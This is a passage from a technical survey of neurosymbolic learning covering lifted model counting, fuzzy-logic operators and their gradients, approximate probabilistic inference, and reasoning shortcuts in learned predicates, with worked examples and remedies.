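A ranking of the objects is another useful addition. Defining a ranking normally takes three variables, but an algorithm that adds objects one at a time can add them in ranked order. Sun and colleagues use this to count networks in which each new member befriends three earlier ones. *Faster Lifting for Ordered Domains with Predecessor Relations* (2025) speeds up counting when formulas can also refer to the object immediately before another in the ranking, and *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) continues the work on rankings. *Weighted First Order Model Counting for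 Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (2025) studies formulas with special axioms on two relations at once.

Weights can also be polynomials, as in *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026). If each true Smokes atom has weight u, the count for three people becomes 512 + 384u + 384u² + 512u³. A single calculation then gives the number of structures for each possible number of smokers.

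### When each person has a different probability

All of this assumes the weights are the same for everyone. A neural predicate breaks this assumption, because a network that estimates Smokes(x) from photographs will give each person a different probability. Suppose it gives Alice 0.6, Bob 0.3 and Carol 0.5, and every friendship has probability 0.5. Alice is now more likely than Bob to be the only smoker, so multiplying by C(3,1) no longer works.

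For the smokers rule, this is easy to fix. The friendships depend only on how many people smoke, so it is enough to know the probability of each number of smokers. A program can find these probabilities by adding people one at a time:

| People included | 0 smokers | 1 smoker | 2 smokers | 3 smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.40 | 0.60 | | |
| Alice and Bob | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 | |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

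For example, the 0.54 is 0.6 × 0.7 for Alice alone plus 0.4 × 0.3 for Bob alone. With one or two smokers, two friendships must be absent, which has probability 0.25. The rule holds with probability 0.14 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.4225. Counting only the cases where Bob smokes gives 0.1425, so the probability that he smokes given the rule is 0.1425 / 0.4225, or about 0.34.

For 1,000 people, the table has about 500,000 entries, while there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of smokers. The result is a polynomial in the network's outputs, so its gradient can train the network just as a ground circuit's can.

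Bui, Huynh and de Salvo Braz (2012), in *Exact Lifted Inference with Distinct Soft Evidence on Every Object*, proved that this works for any one-place predicate in a Markov logic network. Their method first does the symmetric part of the calculation by lifted inference and then adds the individual probabilities in time proportional to n². They tested it on a version of the smokers example in which each person has a different cancer screening result. Exact inference on the ground network ran out of memory at 33 people. The lifted method took 132 seconds for 800 people, compared with 643 for belief propagation, a common approximate method. When they reversed the sign of the smokers rule's weight, belief propagation failed to converge for 200 people, but the lifted method took as long as before.

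Most of that time went into computing the symmetric part, which can be reused for new screening results. A network in training produces new probabilities at every step, so it could also reuse the symmetric part as long as the rules and their weights stay fixed. The table can handle several one-place predicates if it records the number of people in each cell, but it then grows quickly with the number of cells.

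### When each friendship has a different probability

Suppose the network also estimates the probability of each friendship separately. If only Alice smokes, her friendships with Bob and Carol must be absent, and if only Bob smokes, his friendships with Alice and Carol must be absent. These events now have different probabilities, so the number of smokers is no longer enough to calculate the total. According to Kůla and colleagues, counting with a separate weight for every atom is #P-hard even for two-variable formulas with only universal quantifiers.

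Certainty about the relations doesn't help either. Van den Broeck and Davis proved this with rules such as:

∀x ∀y (Smokes(x) ∨ Smokes(y) ∨ ¬Linked(x,y))

If Linked(a,b) is known to be true, the rule requires Alice or Bob to smoke, and if it is false, the rule does not constrain the pair. Adding two similar rules for clauses with negations lets a list of known links encode any propositional formula with two atoms per clause. Counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-complete, although finding one solution is easy. Known facts about a one-place predicate such as Smokes only divide people into known smokers, known non-smokers and the rest.

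Probabilistic databases have the same problem, because they store a separate probability for each fact. Google's Knowledge Vault, an example that Beame and colleagues cite, held 1.6 billion such facts. Here the cost depends heavily on the query. "Some smoker has a friend" is easy even if all the probabilities differ. If Alice smokes with probability pₐ and is a friend of Bob with probability fₐᵦ, and so on, the query's probability is

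1 − ∏ₓ (1 − pₓ × (1 − ∏ᵧ (1 − fₓᵧ)))

This works because no two people x share any of the facts involved. "Some smoker has a friend who coughs" is #P-hard, because the fact that Bob coughs is shared by everyone who might be his friend. If all friendships have the same probability, this query takes only polynomial time. Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu proved that, when facts are independent, every query built from "exists", "and" and "or" is either computable in polynomial time or #P-hard.

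Some relations keep enough structure for lifting to work. In *On the Complexity and Approximation of Binary Evidence in Lifted Inference*, Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2013) consider relations made up of a few blocks. If the only friendships are between members of a choir, who are all friends with one another, a single one-place predicate can replace the whole list:

∀x ∀y (Friends(x,y) ↔ InChoir(x) ∧ InChoir(y))

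The smallest number of such blocks that reproduces a relation is its Boolean rank, and exact inference takes polynomial time if the rank is bounded. But most real relations have nearly the maximum rank. Van den Broeck and Darwiche suggest dropping some blocks, which speeds up inference but changes some of the facts, so the answer is exact only for the altered data.

Kůla and colleagues instead use sparseness. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the graph linking pairs that have known facts or separate weights has bounded treewidth (roughly, if it resembles a tree). All other pairs must share one weight. In tests on the smokers rule with known friendships in groups of three, the algorithm was significantly faster than three other exact counters. A neural network might produce a suitable graph if it scores only a few likely friendships per person, but not if it scores every pair.

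### Few systems combine the two

Very few systems combine exact lifted inference with neural predicates, and the combination has no standard benchmark results. Derkinderen and colleagues build DeepLog on grounded first-order logic because most of the field works that way. The word "lifted" can also be misleading. *Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2015), one of the systems in Marra and colleagues' table, uses it for rules that serve as templates. The program unfolds each rule into a ground network in which copies of the rule share weights, but it does not count interchangeable objects as a group. *LogicMP* (2023) adds quantified Markov logic rules to a neural network as a layer, but computes the probabilities approximately.

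Common benchmarks also give researchers little reason to try lifting. Digit addition has only a few images per example, each with its own probabilities, so there are no large groups to count. Exact lifting is more promising when a network estimates properties of many objects, such as whether each person smokes, and the relations between them share one weight or form a sparse, tree-like graph.

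## Replacing exact inference with soft truth values or approximations

Exact counting can take exponential time, and neither compiled circuits nor lifting avoids this in general. Many builders therefore switch to fuzzy logic, in which every formula has a soft truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true) that a program calculates directly from the values of its parts. The program evaluates each ground instance once, however many structures there are, and it can process a large domain in batches. Soft truth values also provide gradients for gradient descent because they change slightly with every output, whereas strict truth does not change when a network's output moves from 0.6 to 0.7. Other builders keep the probabilities and approximate the count.

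### Logic Tensor Networks

The best-known fuzzy system covers the whole first-order language, including function symbols. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, give each symbol a numerical meaning:

- A constant is a vector or larger array of numbers, such as the pixels of Alice's photograph. Training can also learn the vector.
- A function symbol is a function from vectors to vectors.
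- A predicate is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the vectors of its objects and returns a soft truth value.
- A variable is a list of examples, usually a batch from the dataset.

They recommend product operators for the connectives. "Not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is ab, "a or b" is a + b − ab, and "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab (the Reichenbach implication). If Alice smokes to degree 0.6 and Bob to degree 0.3, and Alice is certainly a friend of Bob, the smokers rule scores 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 for this pair.

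Quantifiers combine the scores of a batch into one number. For n scores a₁ to aₙ, "for all" uses the p-mean error and "there exists" uses the p-mean:

∀: 1 − ((1/n) × Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

∃: ((1/n) × Σ aᵢ^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, "for all" and "there exists" both give the ordinary average of the scores. As p grows, "for all" approaches the lowest score and "there exists" approaches the highest. If three pairs score 0.58, 0.9 and 1, "for all" gives 0.83 with p = 1 and 0.75 with p = 2.

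The program combines the scores of all formulas into an overall satisfaction level, and the training loss is 1 minus that level. Labels can be formulas too. For example, a photograph labeled "smoker" becomes the fact Smokes(a). *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) shows how a rule can correct a network, using the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. A network assigns 0.9 to one object being a chair and 0.95 to a second object being part of it, but gives the second object only 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". These outputs give the rule a score of 0.61. The score's derivative is largest for the second object's "cushion" output, at 0.77, so a training step raises that output the most.

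Some equivalences of ordinary logic can fail with soft truth values. In ordinary logic, "for all x, if x meets the condition, then φ(x)" is equivalent to "for all x that meet the condition, φ(x)". In an example from Badreddine and colleagues, φ scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for three objects, and the first does not meet the condition. Under the first formula, that object scores 1 and the average over all three is 0.83. Under the second, it is excluded and the average over the other two is 0.75.

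Entailment also becomes an approximation. A conclusion follows if it scores at least some threshold, such as 0.9, under all network weights that give the premises at least that score. Badreddine and colleagues' program uses gradient descent to search for weights that satisfy the premises but not the conclusion. Any such weights show that the conclusion does not follow. If the program finds none, it treats the conclusion as entailed, although gradient descent may have missed a counterexample.

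Logic Tensor Networks remain in use. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) lists applications to image interpretation, recommendation and medicine, as well as combinations with large language models. It extends the networks with quantifiers over time steps, positions in a sequence and nodes in a graph, so a rule can require that a property true at one time step is also true at the next.

### What the numbers no longer mean

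In the digit-sum example, image A was a 3 or a 5, image B was a 4 or a 2, and the exact probability of a sum of 7 was 0.54. The table shows the results of applying three common fuzzy logics to the same network outputs. The last column is the derivative of the result's logarithm with respect to the network's score for "A is a 3", which determines how strongly a training step raises that score.

| Method | 3 and 4 | 5 and 2 | Sum is 7 | Push toward "A is a 3" |
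|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Minimum and maximum (Gödel) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Łukasiewicz logic uses max(a + b − 1, 0) for "and" and min(a + b, 1) for "or". The product operators come closest to the exact probability. Their "or" is a + b − ab, so it wrongly subtracts 0.42 × 0.12 for an overlap that cannot occur. A compiled circuit avoids this error because its cases are mutually exclusive.

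Product operators also give wrong truth values when an atom occurs twice in a formula. "If p then p" is true in every structure, but at p = 0.5 it scores 0.75 under the Reichenbach implication. It scores 1 only when p is 0 or 1, so training a network on it pushes a value of 0.6 for p toward 1, even though the formula carries no information about p.

Averages can instead give false formulas high scores and true formulas low ones. If nine objects in ten satisfy a formula completely and one doesn't satisfy it at all, "for all" is false but scores about 0.68 with p = 2. If only one object in ten satisfies the formula, "there exists" is true but scores only about 0.32. A user who reads scores above 0.5 as "true" gets both answers wrong. When objects are processed in batches, a batch without the one exception gives "for all" a perfect score.

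Multiplying a rule's truth values across objects is stricter than averaging them. With 1,000 objects at 0.99 each, the product is about 0.00004. This is the correct probability that the rule holds for every object if the cases are independent, but it is hard to distinguish from the score of a rule that fails everywhere.

Łukasiewicz logic can give a rule a truth value of 1 even when it is uncertain whether the rule holds. In an example from De Smet and De Raedt, happiness requires a coffee or a publication. If happiness has the value 1 and the other two have 0.5 each, the rule scores 1, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If these values were probabilities and the coffee and publication were independent, there would be a 25% chance of having neither, which would violate the rule.

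The Fréchet inequalities limit these errors. No matter how two events depend on each other, the probability of both lies between the Łukasiewicz "and" and the minimum of their probabilities, and the probability of at least one lies between the maximum and the Łukasiewicz "or". For the digit sum, taking the lower limit at every step gives 0.30, and taking the upper limit gives 0.90. The exact answer must lie between these values, but the range is too wide to be of much use, and longer formulas usually make it wider.

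Probabilistic soft logic, which Lise Getoor and colleagues developed, uses Łukasiewicz operators differently, to measure how far each ground instance of a rule is from being fully true. In the smokers example above, the condition has the value 0.6 and the conclusion 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. Each rule has a weight, and the program looks for the soft truth values that minimize the weighted total distance. This problem is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global one, so a solver can find the best values even for very many ground instances. The result is exact for this semantics, but a value of 0.6 for Smokes(b) is not a probability of 0.6. *NeuPSL* (2022) connects the language to neural networks and treats Logic Tensor Networks as another case of the same scheme.

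### Which operators let a network learn

A fuzzy operator can give sensible truth values but work badly for training. The Łukasiewicz "for all" has a nonzero gradient only when the average score is above (n − 1)/n, which is 0.999 for 1,000 objects. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that only one in n! possible inputs meets this condition, or about one in 3.6 million for ten objects. The minimum always has a nonzero gradient, but only for the object with the lowest score. In a rule such as "all ravens are black", that object may be an exception, such as a raven covered in red paint, and training then pushes the network toward a wrong prediction about it.

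The product's gradient with respect to one object's score is the product of all the other scores, so it vanishes along with the product itself. The usual solution is to take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The gradient for a score a is then 1/a, which is largest for the objects that satisfy the rule least. This works directly only if "for all" is the outermost part of the formula. *logLTN* (2023) applies this idea to Logic Tensor Networks by computing in log space.

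Implications are harder because training can correct a violated one in two ways. If the network labels an object a raven but not black, violating the rule that all ravens are black, training can raise the object's score for "black" or lower its score for "raven". Most objects are neither black nor ravens, so lowering the "raven" score is usually right. The middle columns of the next table show how strongly each implication pushes toward each correction for an object that the network rates 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black". The last column comes from van Krieken and colleagues' experiments.

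| Implication (a = condition, c = conclusion) | Push to raise "black" | Push to lower "raven" | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach: 1 − a + ac | 0.1 | 1 | 96.3% |
| Łukasiewicz: min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 | 1 | 96.0% |
| Kleene-Dienes: max(1 − a, c) | 0 | 1 | 95.7% |
| Goguen: c/a if a > c, otherwise 1 | 10 | 0 | 93.6% |
| Gödel: c if a > c, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 | 90.5% |

In these experiments, a network learned to classify MNIST digits with labels for only 1 percent of the images. For the rest, it received rules such as "if x is a zero and y is the same digit as x, then y is a zero". Training on the labels alone gave 95.2 percent accuracy, so the last two implications did worse than using no rules. With the Gödel implication, only 5 percent of the total gradient on conclusions went to conclusions that were true. The Reichenbach implication put 91 percent of its gradient on conditions,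 and 98 percent of that was correct.

Even the Reichenbach implication can produce inconsistent results. Gradient descent may move the truth values of "raven" and "black" from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 1. The network then rates the object as certainly black because it looked like a raven, but also as probably not a raven. Training also keeps adjusting the values for objects that already satisfy the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore passed the implication through an S-shaped curve that flattens the gradient in such cases. This made no difference with Adam, a common training algorithm, but raised accuracy to 97.3 percent with plain gradient descent. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) gives the derivatives of these "sigmoidal" implications in detail.

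When every connective and quantifier came from the same fuzzy logic, the product family scored highest at 96.5 percent, followed by the minimum and maximum at 95.3 percent and Łukasiewicz logic at 94.9 percent. But operators that work well together may fail when combined with operators from other families. In a second task, about digits that add up to 9, the product "and" and "or" scored only 20.3 percent in such a combination, while the Łukasiewicz versions scored 97.0 percent.

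The best result, 98.0 percent, came from such a mixture, with the rules of both tasks. The mixture no longer obeys the usual laws of logic, so two ways of writing the same rule may train the network differently. The gain is also modest, given that training with rules took 112 minutes instead of 35 and a method without any logic had already reached 98.9 percent with 100 labels. The experiments were small and used handwritten digits, so the exact ranking of the operators may not carry over to other tasks, but the gradient problems will because they follow from the formulas.

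### Training a network that a verifier can approve

Related methods train networks to have a property that a separate program, a verifier, then tries to prove. A typical property is robustness, which means that the classification stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given image. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) argues that the biggest obstacle to verification is that most networks never learn the property from their data, so the verifier cannot prove it. A differentiable logic turns the property into a loss for training.

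DL2, one such logic, builds its losses from comparisons between numbers. If an output must be at most 0.2 and is 0.5, the loss is 0.3. If the output is 0.2 or less, the loss is 0. DL2 adds the losses of conditions joined by "and" and multiplies the losses of those joined by "or". A loss of 0 therefore means the whole requirement is met, at least for the inputs tested.

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compare DL2 with fuzzy logics and with STL, a logic first designed for signals that change over time. They checked their proofs by computer and found errors in earlier ones. They also discuss a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that explains why nobody has found an ideal "and". Three properties seem desirable:

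- Improving any one part improves the whole (shadow-lifting).
- "φ and φ" has the same value as φ (idempotence).
- The placement of brackets makes no difference (associativity).

No operator has all three properties. The minimum lacks the first, because improving any part except the worst doesn't change the result. The product lacks the second, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An average lacks the third, and so does STL.

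Robustness quantifies over infinitely many images, and a random batch would probably miss the few that violate it. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the usual training procedure, which searches near each training example for the input that most violates the property, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss there. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, 2025) lets the designer choose the region to search and tests the approach on MNIST and on a controller for a glider drone.

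The search can miss violations, so a low loss does not prove that the property holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls such loss functions the weakest form of property-based training. Certified training gives stronger guarantees but can express fewer properties. A designer who needs certainty still has to run the verifier after training.

### Approximations that keep the probabilities

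The remaining methods estimate the exact probability, so there is a correct answer to compare them with.

Scallop, a system based on Datalog, can keep only the k most probable proofs of a conclusion, while Sinha and colleagues note that ProbLog searches exhaustively. The digit sum has two proofs with a probability above zero, so k = 2 gives the exact answer, 0.54, and k = 1 gives 0.42. If the rules contain no negation, the result is never too high, because it counts only valid proofs, and it is too low by at most the total probability of the discarded proofs. That total may be large, and the program normally doesn't calculate it. For an untrained network and two four-digit numbers that sum to 9,999, all 10,000 proofs are equally probable, so k = 3 gives 0.03 percent of the exact value. Negation reverses the error, because underestimating the probability of a statement overestimates the probability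 of its opposite.

Discarding proofs distorts the gradient even more than the value. With k = 1, the push toward "A is a 3" is 0.30, nearly four times the exact 0.08, because no remaining proof supports the 5. The network may end up assigning nearly all the probability to whichever reading it rated more likely early in training.

Sampling draws structures at random according to the network's probabilities and counts how many satisfy the formula. With 1,000 samples, the estimate for the digit sum is typically off by about 0.016. The error bound doesn't depend on the number of atoms, and 738 samples are enough to be within 0.05 of the exact probability at least 95 percent of the time. The samples that satisfy the formula also give an estimate of the gradient. About 78 percent of them will have a 3 for image A, compared with the network's 70 percent, and the difference matches the exact gradient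 of 0.08, give or take 0.02. DomiKnowS offers such a training loss, which Sinha and colleagues trace to semantic loss.

This bound limits the absolute error, which helps little when the probability is tiny. In the four-digit example, the label has a probability of 0.0001 at the start of training. About 90 percent of the time, 1,000 samples will contain no correct sum, so the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is undefined. If a program already has a list of proofs, a method by Richard Karp and Michael Luby samples from them and bounds the relative error as well. For arbitrary formulas, an efficient method with this guarantee probably does not exist, because it could distinguish zero probability from nonzero and so decide whether a formula can be true.

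The third approach trains a second network to approximate the counter's output. A-NeSI, a method from 2023, creates its own training data by choosing random probabilities, sampling digits from them and running the program forward to get the sum. This takes little computation because adding two numbers is much easier than listing all the pairs with a given sum. After training, a single pass through the second network replaces the count. The approximation error has no general bound. Tests on fresh examples estimate the average error for probabilities like those in the training data, but the main network's outputs change as it learns and may move to probabilities that the second network approximates poorly. Since the main network follows the second network's gradients, it can also learn to exploit the second network's errors.

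### Choosing a method and testing it

Exact inference is the best choice if the formula compiles into a circuit of manageable size. If the circuit is too large, rewriting the program (for example, to add column by column) is worth trying before giving up exact inference. If that fails, the k best proofs suit problems in which a few proofs carry most of the probability, which is more often true of a partly trained network than of a new one. Sampling is better when there are many proofs and the label isn't too improbable. An imitator is worth using when the same program will run very many times. Fuzzy logic is reasonable when the rules only guide training and nobody will read the scores as probabilities. For that use, van Krieken and colleagues' results favor product operators with a logarithmic "for all".

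Any of these methods can be tested on instances small enough to solve exactly:

1. Build instances of increasing size, such as sums of one-, two- and three-digit numbers, and compute the exact probabilities.
2. Run the approximation on the same network outputs, both from an untrained network and from a trained one.
3. Compare the gradients as well as the values. In the digit sum, the minimum and maximum have a smaller error in the value (0.06) than the single best proof (0.12), but they give image A no gradient at all.
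4. Include a statement that is always true, one that is always false, and a "for all" with a single exception.
5. Plot the error against the size of the instance. If it grows steadily over the sizes that can be checked, it will probably be worse at the sizes that can't.

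## Checking that learned predicates mean what their names say

Exact inference guarantees that the answer follows from the predicates, but not that the predicates mean what their names say. When the training labels cover only the answer, as in digit addition, a network can learn the wrong meaning for a predicate and still get every answer right. This is called a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the causes of shortcuts and the known remedies.

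### Correct sums from wrong digits

Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and one network classifies each image separately. Every training pair shows either a 0 and a 1, with the label 1, or a 0 and a 2, with the label 2. Let α(0) be the digit that the network outputs for images of a 0, and likewise for the others. The labels then require that α(0) + α(1) = 1 and α(0) + α(2) = 2, which leaves few possibilities:

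| α(0) | α(1) | α(2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | The truth |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A shortcut |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | Impossible, since −1 is not a digit |

So exactly one wrong reading fits the training pairs: 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1. It has the same training loss as the correct reading, and adding more pairs of the same two kinds would not change that. The error appears only on new combinations. Given a 1 and a 2, for example, the program adds 0 and 1 and returns 1 instead of 3.

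A single example of a digit added to itself removes the shortcut. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 forces α(0) to be 0, which then determines the values of the other two digits. Either 1 + 1 = 2 or 2 + 2 = 4 would also work. The shortcut adds 1 to each digit in one group (here just the 0) and subtracts 1 from each digit in the other. This leaves a sum unchanged only if the pair has one digit from each group, and when a digit is added to itself, both digits are in the same group.

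However, a doubled digit helps settle other digits only if sums connect it to them. The benchmark MNIST-Half has the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two settle 0 and 1, but no sum connects these to 2, 3 or 4. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) lists the two remaining shortcuts, in which the network can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2.

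### When more labels cannot help

For some rules, no amount of label data can show that a network's predicates mean what their names say. One such rule is XOR, which is true when two digits, each a 0 or a 1, differ. A network that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere still gets the right label for every possible pair, including pairs of the same digit.

The smokers rule has the same weakness if all friendships are mutual. It then holds exactly when no smoker is friends with a non-smoker, so swapping smokers and non-smokers doesn't change whether it holds. A network trained only on whether groups of people obey the rule could therefore learn a Smokes predicate that is true of non-smokers. One-way friendships would expose the error. If Alice is a friend of Bob but Bob is not a friend of Alice, the rule fails when Alice smokes and Bob doesn't. With the swapped predicate, it fails when Bob smokes and Alice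 doesn't.

A rule used as a constraint can fail in an even simpler way. The smokers rule, for example, is also true if the network classifies everybody as a non-smoker. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a constraint trivially like this from cases like XOR, where the network learns a different but informative interpretation.

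### Definition and counting

Let g stand for the true values of all the predicates in an example, and let β be the rule that turns these values into a label. A function α from true values to predicted values is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of functions α that the network can learn and that satisfy this equation, minus one for the correct function. Marconato and colleagues derive four causes of shortcuts from this formula: the rule, the combinations of predicate values that occur in the training data, the range of functions the network can represent, and a loss that does not penalize wrong predicates. If the rule gives every combination its own label, there are no shortcuts. The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" gives three of the four combinations the same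 label, so it can allow shortcuts.

The count is easy if every combination occurs in the data and the network can map any combination to any other. A label that fits M combinations then allows M^M mappings, because each of the M can go to any of them. Multiplying over the labels and subtracting 1 gives the number of shortcuts:

- XOR has two combinations per label, so there are 2² × 2² − 1 = 15.
- The stopping rule has three combinations for "stop" and one for "go", so there are 3³ × 1 − 1 = 26.
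- In digit addition, eight pairs add up to 7, which already allows 8⁸ or about 16.8 million mappings for that one label.

Classifying each image separately leaves far fewer shortcuts. XOR then has only one, swapping 0 and 1, and digit addition has none, provided that the training data include each digit paired with itself.

These formulas count only shortcuts that assign one definite output to each combination. A network can also spread its probability over several shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues explain that, with exact probabilistic inference, such mixtures exist only if definite shortcuts do. So if the count is zero, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right predicates. This guarantee does not hold for some fuzzy systems.

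For larger problems, a tool called countrss translates the equation into a propositional formula and estimates its number of solutions. Takemura and colleagues use answer set programming to search for any second reading that fits. Deciding that no second reading exists is coNP-complete, so the worst case is probably intractable, but each of their searches took less than a second. They stopped counting at 10,000:

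| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that keep all values distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic, simplified) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The last two rows probably overstate the problem, because they use only two to eight artificial examples per task, and the full training data may rule out many of these shortcuts.

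### A driving system under a new rule

BDD-OIA consists of dashcam images labeled with the actions the vehicle may take. Marconato and colleagues report that networks trained on it can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still choose the right action, because the vehicle must stop for both.

This confusion does no harm if the rules never change and only the action matters. But suppose someone reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that permits crossing a red light in an emergency. When pedestrians are on the road, the network outputs "red light", and the program correctly derives that the ambulance may go.

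The confusion also undermines explanations and proofs. If the original system stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would be that the light was red. A verifier might prove that the vehicle always stops when Pedestrian is true, but the proof would apply to whatever the network had learned to detect under that name, which might not be pedestrians.

### Label accuracy, predicate accuracy and independence

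An experiment by van Krieken and colleagues shows that label accuracy reveals little about whether learned predicates have their intended meanings. It compares XOR with the traffic light task from the dispute about independent outputs, where the label is whether at most one of two lights is on. That task has no shortcut for a network that classifies the images separately, because a violation occurs only when both images show a 1. The calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so a high value means the network is confidently wrong. All figures are percentages.

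| Network and loss | XOR: labels correct | XOR: digits correct | XOR: calibration error | Traffic light: digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs, usual loss | 99.8 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| One output per combination, usual loss | 99.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| Second digit predicted given the first, usual loss | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| One output per combination, spreading loss | 99.7 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 75.7 |
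| Second digit predicted given the first, spreading loss | 99.9 | 51.0 | 10.2 | 88.8 |

The 45 percent in the first row averages runs that got nearly every digit right and runs that got nearly every digit wrong. Someone who trained a single network would see a label accuracy of almost 100 percent in either case.

The table also helps with the dispute over independence. The network in the third row does not assume independence, yet with the usual loss it learned the swap as often as the independent network and was just as overconfident. So in this experiment, independence made the shortcut harder to detect but not more common. When van Krieken and colleagues trained the independent network with the "spreading" loss, which rewards an even split among the combinations that fit the label, its label accuracy fell to 51.5 percent. The same loss reduced the calibration error of the other two networks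 to between 7 and 10 percent.

This limitation is provably general. Independent outputs can represent every way of dividing probability among the readings only if each true situation has at most two readings and, where there are two, they differ in only one atom. XOR fails this condition because the two readings of a pair differ in both digits.

Faronius and Dos Martires attributed overconfidence to training only on permitted examples. That explanation does not apply to XOR, where the training data include both labels. But they are right that dropping the independence assumption has a drawback when there is no shortcut. On the traffic light task, the network with one output per combination got only 69.3 percent of the digits right, because it treats the three permitted combinations as unrelated classes and its labels never distinguish them.

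### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label some of the predicates, and a few well-chosen labels can be enough. Suppose the training sums are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, and the network must give each digit a different value. Eight assignments of values to digits fit both sums. Labeling an image of a 0 leaves two, and also labeling an image of a 1 leaves only the correct one. In Takemura and colleagues' tests, the MNIST tasks needed one or two such labels, but BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each output.

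*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by classifying each input by its distance from labeled examples, called prototypes. With one labeled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 score on the concepts rose from 4 to 96 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 percent on a Kandinsky task. The method assumes that examples of the same concept form a cluster in the network's internal representation. Results also improved on BDD-OIA, but Marconato and colleagues report that neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels remove all shortcuts there. A pretrained vision-language model could supply the labels more cheaply, but a person should check a sample because such models sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

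Training on several tasks at once also removes shortcuts, at the cost of labels for each task. How well it works depends on the combination. Suppose the training pairs are 4 and 5, with the sum 9, and 3 and 2, with the sum 5. The table shows how many readings fit as the labels become more informative:

| Labels | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 × 3 = 15 |
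| Sum and product | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Exchanging 4 with 5 or 2 with 3 preserves both the sum and the product, although Marconato and colleagues write that the two together leave only the correct solution. The comparison rules out these exchanges.

Reconstruction requires a second network, a decoder, to redraw the image from the predicted values. This rules out readings that merge different digits, such as the earlier shortcut that reads both 0 and 2 as 1, because the decoder would get the same input for both digits and could not redraw both correctly. It does not rule out the XOR swap, because the decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever the predicted value is 1. Streets are also much harder to redraw than digits, so for BDD-OIA the method would need additional information such as outlines of the objects.

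Having the network classify each object separately needs no labels and reduces XOR's 15 shortcuts to one. In photographs, though, another program must first find the objects, and its errors carry over to the predicates. Editing the rules can also help. For example, a rule that red and green lights are never on together helps distinguish red lights from pedestrians, who can appear with a green light. In digit addition, any such edit would change what addition means.

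If shortcuts remain, a system can still report which predicates are uncertain. BEARS (2024) trains an ensemble of networks to predict the labels correctly but to differ in their predicates where possible. In the driving example, one network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another the reverse. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for both predicates and high confidence for green lights, on which the networks agree. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but each has to be trained. NeSyDM achieves similar or better calibration with a single diffusion model, which fills in the predicates step by step. Neither method removes shortcuts, but their uncertainty estimates show which predicates to label first. Marconato and colleagues report that this takes fewer labels than using an ordinary network's uncertainty estimates.

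All of this assumes that the rules are known. If the system also learns the rules, a wrong rule can compensate for wrong predicates, which allows many more shortcuts. In that case, even labelling the predicates does not guarantee that the system finds the right rule.

### A checking procedure

1. Before training, look for symmetries in the rules. If exchanging two predicates, or replacing one with its negation, never changes a label, there is a shortcut that more data of the same kind cannot remove.
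2. List the combinations of predicate values that occur in the training data and use a solver to search for a second reading that fits them all. If it finds one, try the cheap repairs first: add examples that exclude it (such as doubled digits), separate the objects, or add a task.
3. Label a small test sample by hand, with several examples of every predicate value. Report predicate accuracy beside label accuracy, and show which values the network confuses with which.
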